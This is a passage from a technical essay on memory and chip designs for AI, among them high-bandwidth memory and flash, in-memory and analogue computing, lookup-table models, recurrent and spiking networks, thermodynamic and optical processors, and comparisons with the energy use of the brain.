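High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor. It is the standard memory for AI accelerators in 2026. According to Ma and Patterson, the bandwidth of one stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, or about 24% a year. It is also getting more expensive. The price per byte of capacity rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. (All memory prices then rose sharply in 2026.)

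Designers could next stack the processor and the memory vertically. If they put arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an existing HBM stack, the bandwidth stays the same but power use falls by a factor of two to three. A new, wider connection would raise the bandwidth as well. Heat is the main obstacle, because a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the circuits slowly, since generating text needs little arithmetic. A chip built this way would be less useful for training.

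High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives, and holds about ten times as much as HBM at a similar read speed. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the development. In 2025, SanDisk planned to deliver the first samples in late 2026. Researchers are designing inference systems around it, including *FLINT* (2026) and *FlashAccel* (2026).

A read from flash takes microseconds and returns at least 4,096 bytes, compared with under 100 nanoseconds and 32 bytes for HBM. Writing also wears flash out. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend it for weights that stay fixed during inference and for reference material that changes slowly, and they rule it out for the key-value cache.

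Unlike faster HBM, this memory would change the relative efficiency of different designs. A dense model of 500 billion one-byte weights would fit on a single flash stack but would take about 305 milliseconds per token. A mixture of experts of the same size that activates 3% of its weights would take about 9 milliseconds. As with inactive neurons, most of this advantage disappears in large batches. If 64 tokens each activated a random 3%, the stack would have to deliver 86% of the weights, and each step would take about 260 milliseconds.

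### Computing inside the memory

In-memory computing avoids moving the weights by doing the arithmetic where they are stored. In the digital version, manufacturers add small processors to the memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have built such products. Ma and Patterson estimate that this approach gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. However, programmers must divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 million bytes that rarely exchange data. The processors are also slow, because the manufacturing process for memory makes poor logic circuits. For data centres, Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip close to the memory. This gives a smaller gain, 2- to 5-fold, but allows pieces about a thousand times larger. They think processors on the memory chips could still suit phones, which run smaller models for one user.

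Analogue in-memory computing goes further by doing the multiplication inside the memory itself. It uses a crossbar, a grid of wires with a device at each crossing whose electrical conductance represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up along each output wire, so the grid multiplies a whole table of weights by a list of inputs in one step. Optical and thermodynamic devices also compute with physical quantities, but they have different limits.

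Analogue chips make errors that digital ones don't. Chen, Cong and colleagues describe noise, uneven response and drift as "largely unresolved barriers" for large crossbars in many of the new memory materials. They say in-memory designs have the best energy efficiency available today, but that scaling them to larger models is a significant challenge.

Conversion also uses energy, because the rest of the system needs digital numbers. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that converters and calibration can cancel the energy savings, and that the savings are small if crossbars handle only part of the model. If crossbars took over work that accounted for 80% of the energy and used none themselves, the whole system's energy efficiency would still improve only fivefold. Attention is poorly suited to crossbars because its keys and values change with every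 token, while crossbars work best with fixed weights.

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025) describes a design that stores keys and values in two arrays of gain cells, which hold a number as charge on a capacitor and are easy to rewrite. The first array multiplies the query by the keys and sends the resulting scores to the second array as electrical pulses, without converting them to digital form. The second array uses the scores to combine the values, and only the final result goes through a digital counter. Converting every score would take a lot of time and energy, because the number of scores grows with the length of the text.

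The review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that this design reduces energy use by up to four orders of magnitude and latency by up to two, compared with GPUs. These figures come from simulations and cover only attention. Paul Manea, who wrote that part of the review, also worked on the design.

The effect on a whole model would be much smaller. Llama 3.1 70B, a transformer from Meta, stores about 0.33 million bytes in its cache per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, an H100 would take about 10 milliseconds per token to read the cache and 21 milliseconds to read the weights. Even if attention took no time, the model would be only about 1.5 times faster for a single user. With 100 users at 6,000 tokens of context each, reading the caches would take about 60 milliseconds per step, so removing attention's share of the time would make the system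 almost four times faster.

Another problem is that charge leaks from the silicon gain cells with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. If the rest of the model took 21 milliseconds per token, less than 2% of the charge would remain by the next token unless the chip refreshed it. Cells made from other semiconductors can hold their charge for orders of magnitude longer. But like NorthPole, the design would mainly make transformers more efficient.

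### Very large lookup memories

A model with a lookup memory could gain more than an ordinary transformer from cheap, spacious memory. It reads only a few rows of a large learned table for each token, so enlarging the table adds knowledge but almost no arithmetic. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2025), Berges and colleagues at Meta tested tables of up to 128 billion parameters. Their models beat dense models that had used more than twice as much computation, especially on factual questions. The model finds rows by comparing a query with stored keys, so the chip can't determine which rows it needs until it reaches the memory layer.

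DeepSeek's Engram removes this delay. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software uses a fixed formula to turn the last two tokens into eight row numbers, and the last three tokens into another eight. At the end of "New York City", for example, it looks up rows for "York City" and "New York City". A gate then compares the rows with the model's current internal state and reduces their influence if they don't fit the context. Since the row numbers depend only on the text, the chip can fetch the rows while it is still computing earlier layers.

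Cheng and colleagues compared this with an ordinary mixture of experts with the same total parameters and operations per token. They found that models did best with 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table and the rest in experts. Models with a larger share in the table did worse, because a table can't replace computation.

At 27 billion parameters, the model with a table scored 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 50.9 for the model without one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 60.4 compared with 57.4. The saving in computation was modest: the model with a table needed 46,000 training steps to reach the error the other model had after 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09. The true gain may be slightly larger, because the 46,000-step version had not completed its training schedule. On long texts, the model with a table matched the other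 model's prediction error after 41,000 steps.

The first table lowered the error from 1.634 to 1.622, and one about three times as large lowered it to 1.610 with no extra operations per token. Across a wider range of table sizes, the error fell along a power law, so even larger tables should continue to help. So far, though, the tables have lowered the error by less than a fifth as much as the switch from a dense model to mixture of experts, which lowered it from 1.768 to 1.634.

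This design works with existing memory. In a test on dense models, Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in the ordinary main memory of the computer that hosts the GPU, and generation slowed by at most 2.8%. Developers have since adopted the idea in released mixture-of-experts models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists Engram as part of DeepSeek's new model, which has 552 billion parameters according to a 2026 report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

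Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has a table of 20.5 billion parameters in addition to the 35 billion in its name. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, calculates that the model reads 16 rows of this table, or 4,096 bytes, for each token. Unsloth's guide, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, explains how to keep the table on an SSD, so that a compressed version of the model needs only about 18 GB of faster memory.

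Each token requires so little reading that fast memory is unnecessary. Even if every row were on a different page of flash, a token would need only 65,536 bytes, so the slow flash card in the table above could supply the rows for about 60,000 tokens a second at its full rate. High-bandwidth flash would help more with designs like Meta's, which can't fetch rows early and so need quick access, though its microsecond delays would still be a disadvantage. Several machines could also save memory by sharing one table. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes doing this with CXL, a standard for attaching extra memory.

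### Recurrent networks with large states

A recurrent network stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, which the chip must read and rewrite for every token. The chip can read the weights once for many users, but each user has a separate state, so serving more users does not reduce the memory traffic for each state. Faster memory is therefore valuable even on a busy server.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model also had a state of 1 billion bytes per user and served 100 users. At an H100's bandwidth, reading and writing the states would take 60 milliseconds per step and reading the shared weights 21, or 81 in total. The arithmetic would take about 14. (The data would need several chips, which would shorten all of these times by about the same factor.) Without the states, a step would take 21 milliseconds, so the large state makes the model almost four times slower.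 With memory ten times as fast, all the reading and writing would take 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic would then determine the step time with or without the states, so the large state would add almost no time.

This does change relative costs, but a transformer with a long context benefits in the same way. In Llama 3.1 70B, reading the cache for about 6,000 tokens moves as much data as reading and rewriting the 1-billion-byte state. The state has an advantage only for longer texts, and smaller transformer caches are reducing that advantage. Wallstreetcn reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much HBM for its cache as the company's previous model, and that its cache is 437 times smaller than that of the company's first model.

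Faster memory would also make larger states practical, but they may not produce better models. Merrill and colleagues found that their recurrent and hybrid networks had about the same scaling exponents as the transformer. Those networks had states small enough to run well on GPUs, so we can't infer from the results how well a network with a much larger state would perform.

### Models that update their weights

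A model that learns while it runs can even develop different weights for each user. If 100 users each had a private copy of all 70 billion weights, reading the copies would take 2.1 seconds per step, instead of 21 milliseconds for one shared copy. Memory ten times as fast would cut this to 0.21 seconds, while the shared model would take 14 milliseconds. The private copies would then be 15 times slower than the shared model, instead of 100 times. A practical design would therefore update only a small part of its weights for each user, which would make its memory demands similar to those of a recurrent network with a large state.

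How often a model updates its weights also limits which memory it can use. If a flash cell survived 10,000 rewrites, a model that changed its weights at every token and produced 50 tokens a second would wear it out in 200 seconds. With one update a day, the same cell would last 27 years. High-bandwidth flash could therefore hold a model that updates each night, but one that learns from each token would need HBM or on-chip memory.

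Lookup tables offer a way to update a model with less computation, because each training example changes only a few rows. The early evidence is mixed. In a study Kellogg cites, a model updated only through its table kept more of its earlier ability in mathematics and coding than one updated with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. But it learned less of the new material.

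## Sequential, spiking, analogue and optical machines and the designs that need them

Recurrent networks have the strongest theoretical case of any neglected design. If a widely believed conjecture is true, a small recurrent network can do some tasks that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do for texts of every length. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, needed far more computation than a transformer to model ordinary language, but GPUs run recurrent networks so inefficiently that researchers have seldom trained large ones.

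### Why each step has to wait

A simple recurrent network updates its state, a list of D numbers, for every token:

h<sub>t</sub> = f(W h<sub>t−1</sub> + U x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the current token, h<sub>t−1</sub> is the state after the previous token, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. In training, the chip has the whole text in advance, so it can multiply all the tokens by U at once. It can't do the same with W, because W multiplies the previous state, which the chip has to compute first.

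If D is 4,096, W has 16.8 million weights, and an H100 takes about 10 microseconds to read them from main memory at 16 bits each. The multiplication for one text takes only 0.03 microseconds. To stay busy, the chip has to process nearly 300 texts at the same time. With texts of 8,192 tokens, that is 2.4 million tokens per GPU. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs with at most 16 million tokens per batch. A batch of that size would be enough for only seven GPUs used in this way. A transformer doesn't have this problem, because it applies each table to all the tokens of a text together.

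*FlashRNN* (2024), by Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, keeps W on the chip between steps instead of reading it again, and runs up to 50 times faster than standard code. But the processors still have to exchange their parts of the state after every step. If each exchange takes 2 microseconds, a text of 8,192 tokens takes at least 16 milliseconds per layer, and adding chips does not shorten this.

Removing the nonlinear function solves the problem. A linear network has the update h<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>t</sub>, where A<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> depend only on the current token. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

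h<sub>t</sub> = (A<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t−1</sub>) h<sub>t−2</sub> + (A<sub>t</sub>b<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>t</sub>)

When each step of a recurrent network depends linearly on the previous state, the chip can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes 13 rounds for 8,192 tokens instead of 8,192 steps. Modern recurrent networks such as Gated DeltaNet are linear in this way.

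### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

State tracking is the standard example of a task that suits recurrence. Five cups in a row can be arranged in 120 ways. Given a list of instructions for rearranging them, a recurrent network can store the current arrangement and update it after each instruction, however long the list is. Tracking the variables in a computer program or the pieces in a game requires the same ability.

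A transformer processes the whole list in the same number of layers, whether it has ten instructions or ten thousand. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that, as a result, circuits of constant depth can do anything a transformer does in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. These circuits have polynomial size and use threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC<sup>0</sup>.

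The cup problem belongs to a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, which allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is among the hardest in that class. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every length in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

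Results from small experiments are consistent with the theory. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that transformers with two and six layers failed on the five-cup problem even at lengths they had seen in training. On easier problems of the same kind, an LSTM stayed exact on longer lists, while the transformers got at most three lists in a thousand entirely right. These were tiny models, so the results are weak evidence of what a transformer with a hundred layers could learn.

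Nobody appears to have settled whether TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, despite the many results in complexity theory in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles mentions such a separation. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard it is to compute certain polynomials. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), also from November, still assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ.

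Some limits don't depend on the conjecture. The same paper describes a result that transformers with an intermediate level of precision can track only states that never cycle, so they can't track parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. TC<sup>0</sup> is also only an upper limit. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that transformers with fixed precision fail on some problems in TC<sup>0</sup>.

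### How much the limit matters in practice

The theorem covers texts of every length, but real texts are finite. A network can combine rearrangements in pairs, as in the linear recurrence, so the number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Tracking 8,192 instructions takes about 13 rounds of combining. A large transformer has enough layers for that, though training may not find this solution.

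A transformer can also write down its intermediate results and read them back. Each written token is a serial step, and Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a polynomial number of such steps lets a transformer solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Reasoning models work this way, so the trade-off is mostly about speed. A 70-billion-parameter transformer on an H100 takes 21 milliseconds per token for a single user, so writing down 1,000 arrangements takes 21 seconds. The recurrent layer described above could do 1,000 updates in 10 milliseconds.

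*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for serial computation. It argues that physical simulation, mathematical reasoning and planning include problems in which each step depends on the last, so a wider network or more chips cannot replace additional steps. The paper also proves that diffusion models have the same limit, although they seem sequential because they refine an output many times. It concludes that developers should design both models and hardware for serial speed. However, the proofs concern the hardest cases of a problem, and the theory does not establish how often useful tasks require those cases, which is an empirical question.

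Serial hardware would also have less room to improve than parallel hardware. Processor clock speeds have hardly risen since the mid-2000s, because faster switching produces too much heat, and most later gains came from running more operations in parallel. A chip that stored a model's weights next to its arithmetic units could substantially cut the microseconds each step takes, but this would probably be a one-time gain rather than a yearly one.

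Linear networks need less serial hardware than Merrill and Sabharwal's trade-off seemed to imply. In many of them, the factors that carry the state forward lie between 0 and 1, so old information can only fade. If a factor can also be −1, the network can flip a sign each time it reads a one, which solves parity. Grazzi and colleagues extended this idea in 2025. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), they showed that suitable linear recurrences can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports the same ability for Gated DeltaNet with negative factors, even at fixed precision. This covers the five-cup problem, which has finitely many states.

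So a design that GPUs already run well can do the task that was supposed to require a neglected one. It needs about 13 rounds of combining instead of constant depth, a small loss of parallelism. That leaves nonlinear networks with the problems whose state is unbounded or whose steps don't combine. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even simple recurrent networks can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, under certain assumptions. Those assumptions include idealised features that no chip provides, such as unlimited precision.

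### Training nonlinear networks in parallel

Researchers have also found ways to train nonlinear recurrent networks on GPUs without computing the states in order. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) developed the largest demonstration in *ParaRNN*, building on a method that Lim and colleagues published in 2023. They treat the unknown states as one large system of equations:

h<sub>t</sub> − f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) = 0, for every t

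The chip starts with a guess for all the states. Newton's method then replaces the nonlinear function with a straight-line approximation near the current guess, which gives a linear recurrence for the corrections. The chip can solve this recurrence in a few rounds by combining steps. It applies the corrections and repeats the process until the states stop changing.

The linear recurrence requires a table J<sub>t</sub> for each token of how each number in the new state depends on each number in the old one. Combining two full tables takes about D<sup>3</sup> multiplications, or 69 billion when D is 4,096. Danieli and colleagues therefore changed the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative, so that within a layer each number in the state depends on very few others. The tables then have few nonzero entries, so the number of multiplications grows with D instead of D<sup>3</sup>.

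This made training up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step version. Better sequential code would reduce that figure, since *FlashRNN* already improved on standard code by up to 50 times. The more important result is that the researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, far larger than any earlier nonlinear recurrent language model, and that these predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. (Mamba-2 is a linear recurrent design.)

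ParaRNN is close to a direct test of the hardware lottery. Software removed much of the neglected design's handicap, and the design only matched the transformer. But the test used simplified cells, in which the numbers in the state could no longer mix freely within a layer, and that mixing might be what makes a nonlinear network better. Prediction error on ordinary text may also be a poor measure of state tracking, because few words depend on long chains of updates.

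Newton's method helps only some networks. After k rounds only the first k states are certain to be exact, so in the worst case the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows when it converges quickly. If small changes to the state fade over time, the chip can find all the states in time that grows with the square of the logarithm of the text's length. If small changes grow, as they do in a chaotic system, the method is too slow to be useful.

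Networks of the second kind would still need fast serial hardware, but they are also hard to train. Training passes the error backwards through the same tables J<sub>t</sub>. In a chaotic network the product of these tables grows with every step, so the error signal explodes and gradient descent fails. The networks that only a serial chip could run quickly are therefore largely the ones that today's training methods handle worst. A new training method might change this, and it would probably have to come before the chip.

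### Spiking chips

Spiking networks suit GPUs even less than other recurrent networks do. Each unit keeps a running total that rises or falls as input arrives and leaks away over time. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a brief signal, called a spike, to the units connected to it and resets. On a spiking chip, a unit that receives no input uses almost no energy for computing. Kashif and colleagues explain that energy use on such chips depends on the number of meaningful events rather than on clock cycles.

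The possible saving depends on how often units fire and how long the network runs. If a share r of the units fires at each time step and the network takes T steps to reach an answer, it does r × T times as many additions as a dense network does multiply-and-add steps. With 10% of units firing, that is 40% as many over 4 steps and 200% as many over 20. In the second case, any saving has to come from an addition using less energy than a multiply-and-add step. Xu and colleagues warn that routing spikes takes more energy as activity rises, and that converting an ordinary network into a spiking one adds overhead and can reduce its sparsity. They find the gains most reliable in always-on sensors that seldom detect anything.

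Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known spiking research chip. Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model to it in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. The model has 370 million parameters, and its weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it needs additions instead of multiplications. It replaces attention with a simple recurrent layer, whose state the chip can store next to its computing circuits. The model is only loosely a spiking network, because it uses Loihi 2's ability to send whole numbers as well as plain spikes. In preliminary results, it ran at up to three times the speed and used half the energy of transformers on a small GPU for portable devices. The researchers did not train the model on Loihi 2.

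SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much larger but has a weaker connection to spiking hardware. The *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 7 and 76 billion parameters, which the team trained and ran on GPUs from the Chinese firm MetaX. The team started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an existing transformer, replaced its attention with forms that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer did.

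That speedup comes from the more efficient attention, and linear recurrent networks have the same advantage without spikes. The spiking itself made about 69% of the signals zero, which would save at most a factor of 3.2 on the operations that use them, and only on a chip that can skip the zeros. The report's energy savings are calculations for such a chip. SpikingBrain does show that engineers can convert a large transformer into a spiking form at moderate cost and without training from scratch, so developers would not need years to produce models for a good spiking chip.

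### Thermodynamic sampling

Digital chips spend energy suppressing electrical noise. A thermodynamic computer uses the noise as a source of random numbers. In the design from Extropic, an American start-up, each cell is a small transistor circuit that keeps flipping between 0 and 1, with a voltage that controls how much time it spends in each. Wires from neighbouring cells set the voltage, so

probability that x<sub>i</sub> = 1 is σ(Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)

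where the w<sub>ij</sub> are learned weights, b<sub>i</sub> is a learned bias, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the cells update repeatedly, the pattern of ones and zeros settles into a sample from the distribution that the weights define.

This favours Boltzmann machines, a type of network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski introduced in the 1980s. Researchers largely abandoned them because sampling on a digital computer takes many small random steps, so they plausibly lost the hardware lottery. Even on suitable hardware, though, a more expressive model takes longer to sample, because the cells rarely cross between separate clusters in a distribution, such as shirts and shoes. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues at Extropic (2025) address this in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* by chaining several simple machines together. Each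 machine removes a little noise from the previous one's output, as a diffusion model does.

Their analysis indicates that such a chip could match GPU-based image generators while using about 10,000 times less energy. The task was to produce 784-pixel black-and-white pictures of clothing. The researchers tested the random-number circuit in silicon, but they trained and evaluated the models in simulation and calculated the full chip's energy use. They have not shown that the approach works for language, where each choice can depend on a word thousands of tokens earlier. Cells that connect only to near neighbours would have to pass that information along step by step.

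### Optical processors

An optical processor represents inputs as the brightness or phase of light and weights as the settings of components that the light passes through. Dimming a beam multiplies its brightness by a weight, and beams that land on the same detector add up. Light does this very quickly and with little loss, but the chip has to convert electrical signals into light and back. Nonlinear functions are also hard to compute with light, so most designs return to electronics after every layer.

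Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n by n table takes n<sup>2</sup> multiplications but only about 2n conversions. If each conversion takes 1 picojoule, conversions use 0.03 picojoules per multiplication when n is 64 and 0.0005 when n is 4,096. Optical processors are therefore best at large dense tables, so the transformer is one of the designs they suit most. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) predicts from small experiments and simulations that good optical hardware could run the largest transformers of the time with 100 times less energy than digital chips, and that the advantage would grow with the width of the model. But optical components are far larger than transistors, so a chip can't hold a table anywhere near 4,096 by 4,096. It has to load new weights repeatedly, and each load requires more conversions.

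Lightmatter built the most complete optical processor to date that runs ordinary models. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, all at nearly the accuracy of digital chips. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, more than the 0.7 that an H100, a GPU from 2022, uses at its peak 16-bit rate.

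Microsoft's analogue optical computer suits equilibrium networks, which repeat the same layer until the state stops changing and are slow on GPUs for the same reason as recurrent networks. Tiny lights represent the state, a modulator holds the weights, and detectors add up the results. Analogue circuits then apply the nonlinear function and send the signal back to the lights without converting it to digital form. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) projects that a mature version would be over 100 times more energy-efficient than a GPU. The largest network the team ran had 4,096 weights, and they trained it on a digital computer.

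### Whether the biggest gains come from the smallest tasks

The results cover an enormous range, from a gain of 10,000 times to none at all:

| Machine | Mechanism | Design it favours | Largest model run | Reported gain | Baseline | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, images | Event-driven circuits with local memory | Linear recurrent networks | Small image classifier | 1,000 times less energy | Same model on a small GPU, one input at a time | Inference |
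| Loihi 2, language | The same | Recurrent networks with three-valued weights | 370 million parameters | Up to 3 times the speed, half the energy | Transformers on a small GPU | Inference |
| SpikingBrain | Spiking imitated on GPUs | Spiking networks with cheap attention | 76 billion parameters | Over 100 times sooner first token at 4 million tokens (7-billion model) | Ordinary transformer on GPUs | Both, but not on a spiking chip |
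| Extropic | Random bits from transistor noise | Chained Boltzmann machines | Generator of 784-pixel images | About 10,000 times less energy | Image generators on a GPU | Inference, by simulation and calculation |
| Lightmatter | Light passing through adjustable components | Wide dense layers | ResNet and BERT | None in energy per operation | H100 at peak rate | Inference |
| Microsoft | Repeated optical and analogue loop | Equilibrium networks | 4,096 weights | Over 100 times less energy, projected | GPU | Inference |

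The two results from Loihi 2 make the cleanest comparison, because both use the same chip and a small GPU as the baseline. *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2 for Efficient Streaming Sequence Processing* (Meyer, Weidel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Loihi 2 used 1,000 times less energy than the GPU to run an image classifier that read pictures one pixel at a time. For the much larger language model, Loihi 2 used half as much energy as the GPU. The GPU did better than Loihi 2 on the image classifier when it could process the pictures in batches, so most of the thousandfold gain depended on working without batches, which GPUs handle badly.

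Small tasks exaggerate the gain because a GPU wastes most of its capacity on them. A network with half a million weights needs about a million operations, which would take an H100 one nanosecond at its peak rate. Starting a program on a GPU takes several microseconds. If it takes 5 microseconds, the GPU does useful arithmetic 0.02% of the time, and a machine without the delay could be 5,000 times faster even if it did arithmetic at the same speed. A small network also fits on one experimental chip, while a larger one has to be spread over many chips that exchange data.

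IBM's NorthPole is an exception, with a 73-fold energy advantage on a 3-billion-parameter transformer, although the GPUs it was compared with were running in an inefficient mode. Optical theory also predicts that gains should grow with size, and six results with different baselines can't establish a law. Kashif and colleagues say such comparisons are hard because teams reported results in incompatible units and chose tasks that favoured their own chips before a consortium proposed a common set of tests, NeuroBench, in 2023. Still, among the machines in the table, no measurement on a language model shows an energy gain above twofold, and the two largest figures come from tasks that are trivial for a GPU.

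None of these machines has trained a language model. Training is harder than running a trained model because it has to store the results of every layer for the backward pass, and small analogue errors build up over millions of updates. However, in 2023 Pai and colleagues trained a network with three layers of four channels each on an optical chip by sending light through the chip in both directions.

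### The brain as proof of possibility

The brain is the best evidence that a very different machine can work. It runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of the power of one H100. Its connections store what it has learned and take part in the computation, so it has no separate memory to read from. Its activity is also sparse. Peter Lennie estimated in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) that spikes use so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical neurons can be substantially active at once.

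Comparing the brain with a chip requires an estimate of the brain's computation. Joe Carlsmith made the most careful one for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method multiplies the brain's roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections by how often signals cross them, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

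By the middle estimate, an H100 has about the computing power of a brain but uses 35 times as much power. If chips keep becoming 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year, ordinary progress would close that gap in about 11 years. If the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the gap is about 3,500-fold and would take 24 years to close. If it performs 10<sup>13</sup>, the H100 is already more energy-efficient than the brain.

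The brain's advantage is larger in learning. Over its first 20 years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100s at 40% utilisation uses about 4.9 million, or 1,400 times as much. Carlsmith's range decides whether this advantage comes from better hardware or from better learning:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Operations in 20 years | Compared with the training run | Energy per operation compared with the H100s |
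|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,600 times fewer | About the same |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 16 times fewer | 90 times less |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 times more | 9,000 times less |

If the low estimate is right, the brain's efficiency comes from its learning method, and a programmer who discovered that method could run it on existing GPUs. If the high estimate is right, the brain uses operations no more efficiently than a language model, and its advantage comes from its hardware. We can't infer which estimate is right from the brain's existence. Steve Byrnes forecasts a sudden change to a brain-like method of learning, which would fit the low estimate better than the high one.

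Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, which suggests that method matters a lot. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because children also learn by seeing, touching and moving, and because evolution shaped the brain's structure over hundreds of millions of years. Neither the 20 watts nor Carlsmith's figure includes evolution's contribution.

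The brain is also less efficient than it looks at the work that language models do. A person speaks about 2.5 words a second, so the brain uses roughly 8 joules per word. An H100 serving 256 users with a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 36 milliseconds to generate a token for each of them, which uses about 0.1 joules per token. The GPU saves energy by sharing one set of weights among many users, which a brain can't do. The comparison is rough, because the brain does much else while speaking and the GPU figure leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. A machine that matched the brain's energy use but could also serve only one user would be valuable in a robot or a phone, but much less so in a data centre.

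The brain proves that general intelligence can run on 20 watts with slow, unreliable parts, but not that a factory can make such a machine. Its sparse spikes may be only biology's way of sending signals along thin, leaky fibres, rather than the reason for its efficiency. Engineers may reach the same efficiency by another route. Chen and colleagues set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years by combining better algorithms, stacked memory and new kinds of chips. Their target, which would mean doubling efficiency every year, does not require a brain-like machine.

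### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks in use today, points out that digital computers separate software from hardware. The same weights give the same results on any chip of a given type, so a developer can copy a model at will, and it survives the loss of any one machine. This requires precise circuits that use a lot of power. A machine closer to the brain, built from cheap analogue parts that differ from chip to chip, would have to learn to use the peculiarities of its own hardware. Its weights would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" and thinks it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

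Such a machine would also need a new way to learn, because backpropagation requires an exact model of what each layer computes, and nobody has one for a chip whose components vary in unknown ways. Hinton's forward-forward method runs the network once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, so no error signal travels backwards. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one network reached an error rate of 1.36%, about the same as with backpropagation, but needed roughly 60 passes through the data instead of 20. Hinton reports that the method generalises somewhat less well on several toy problems, and he doesn't expect it to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful.

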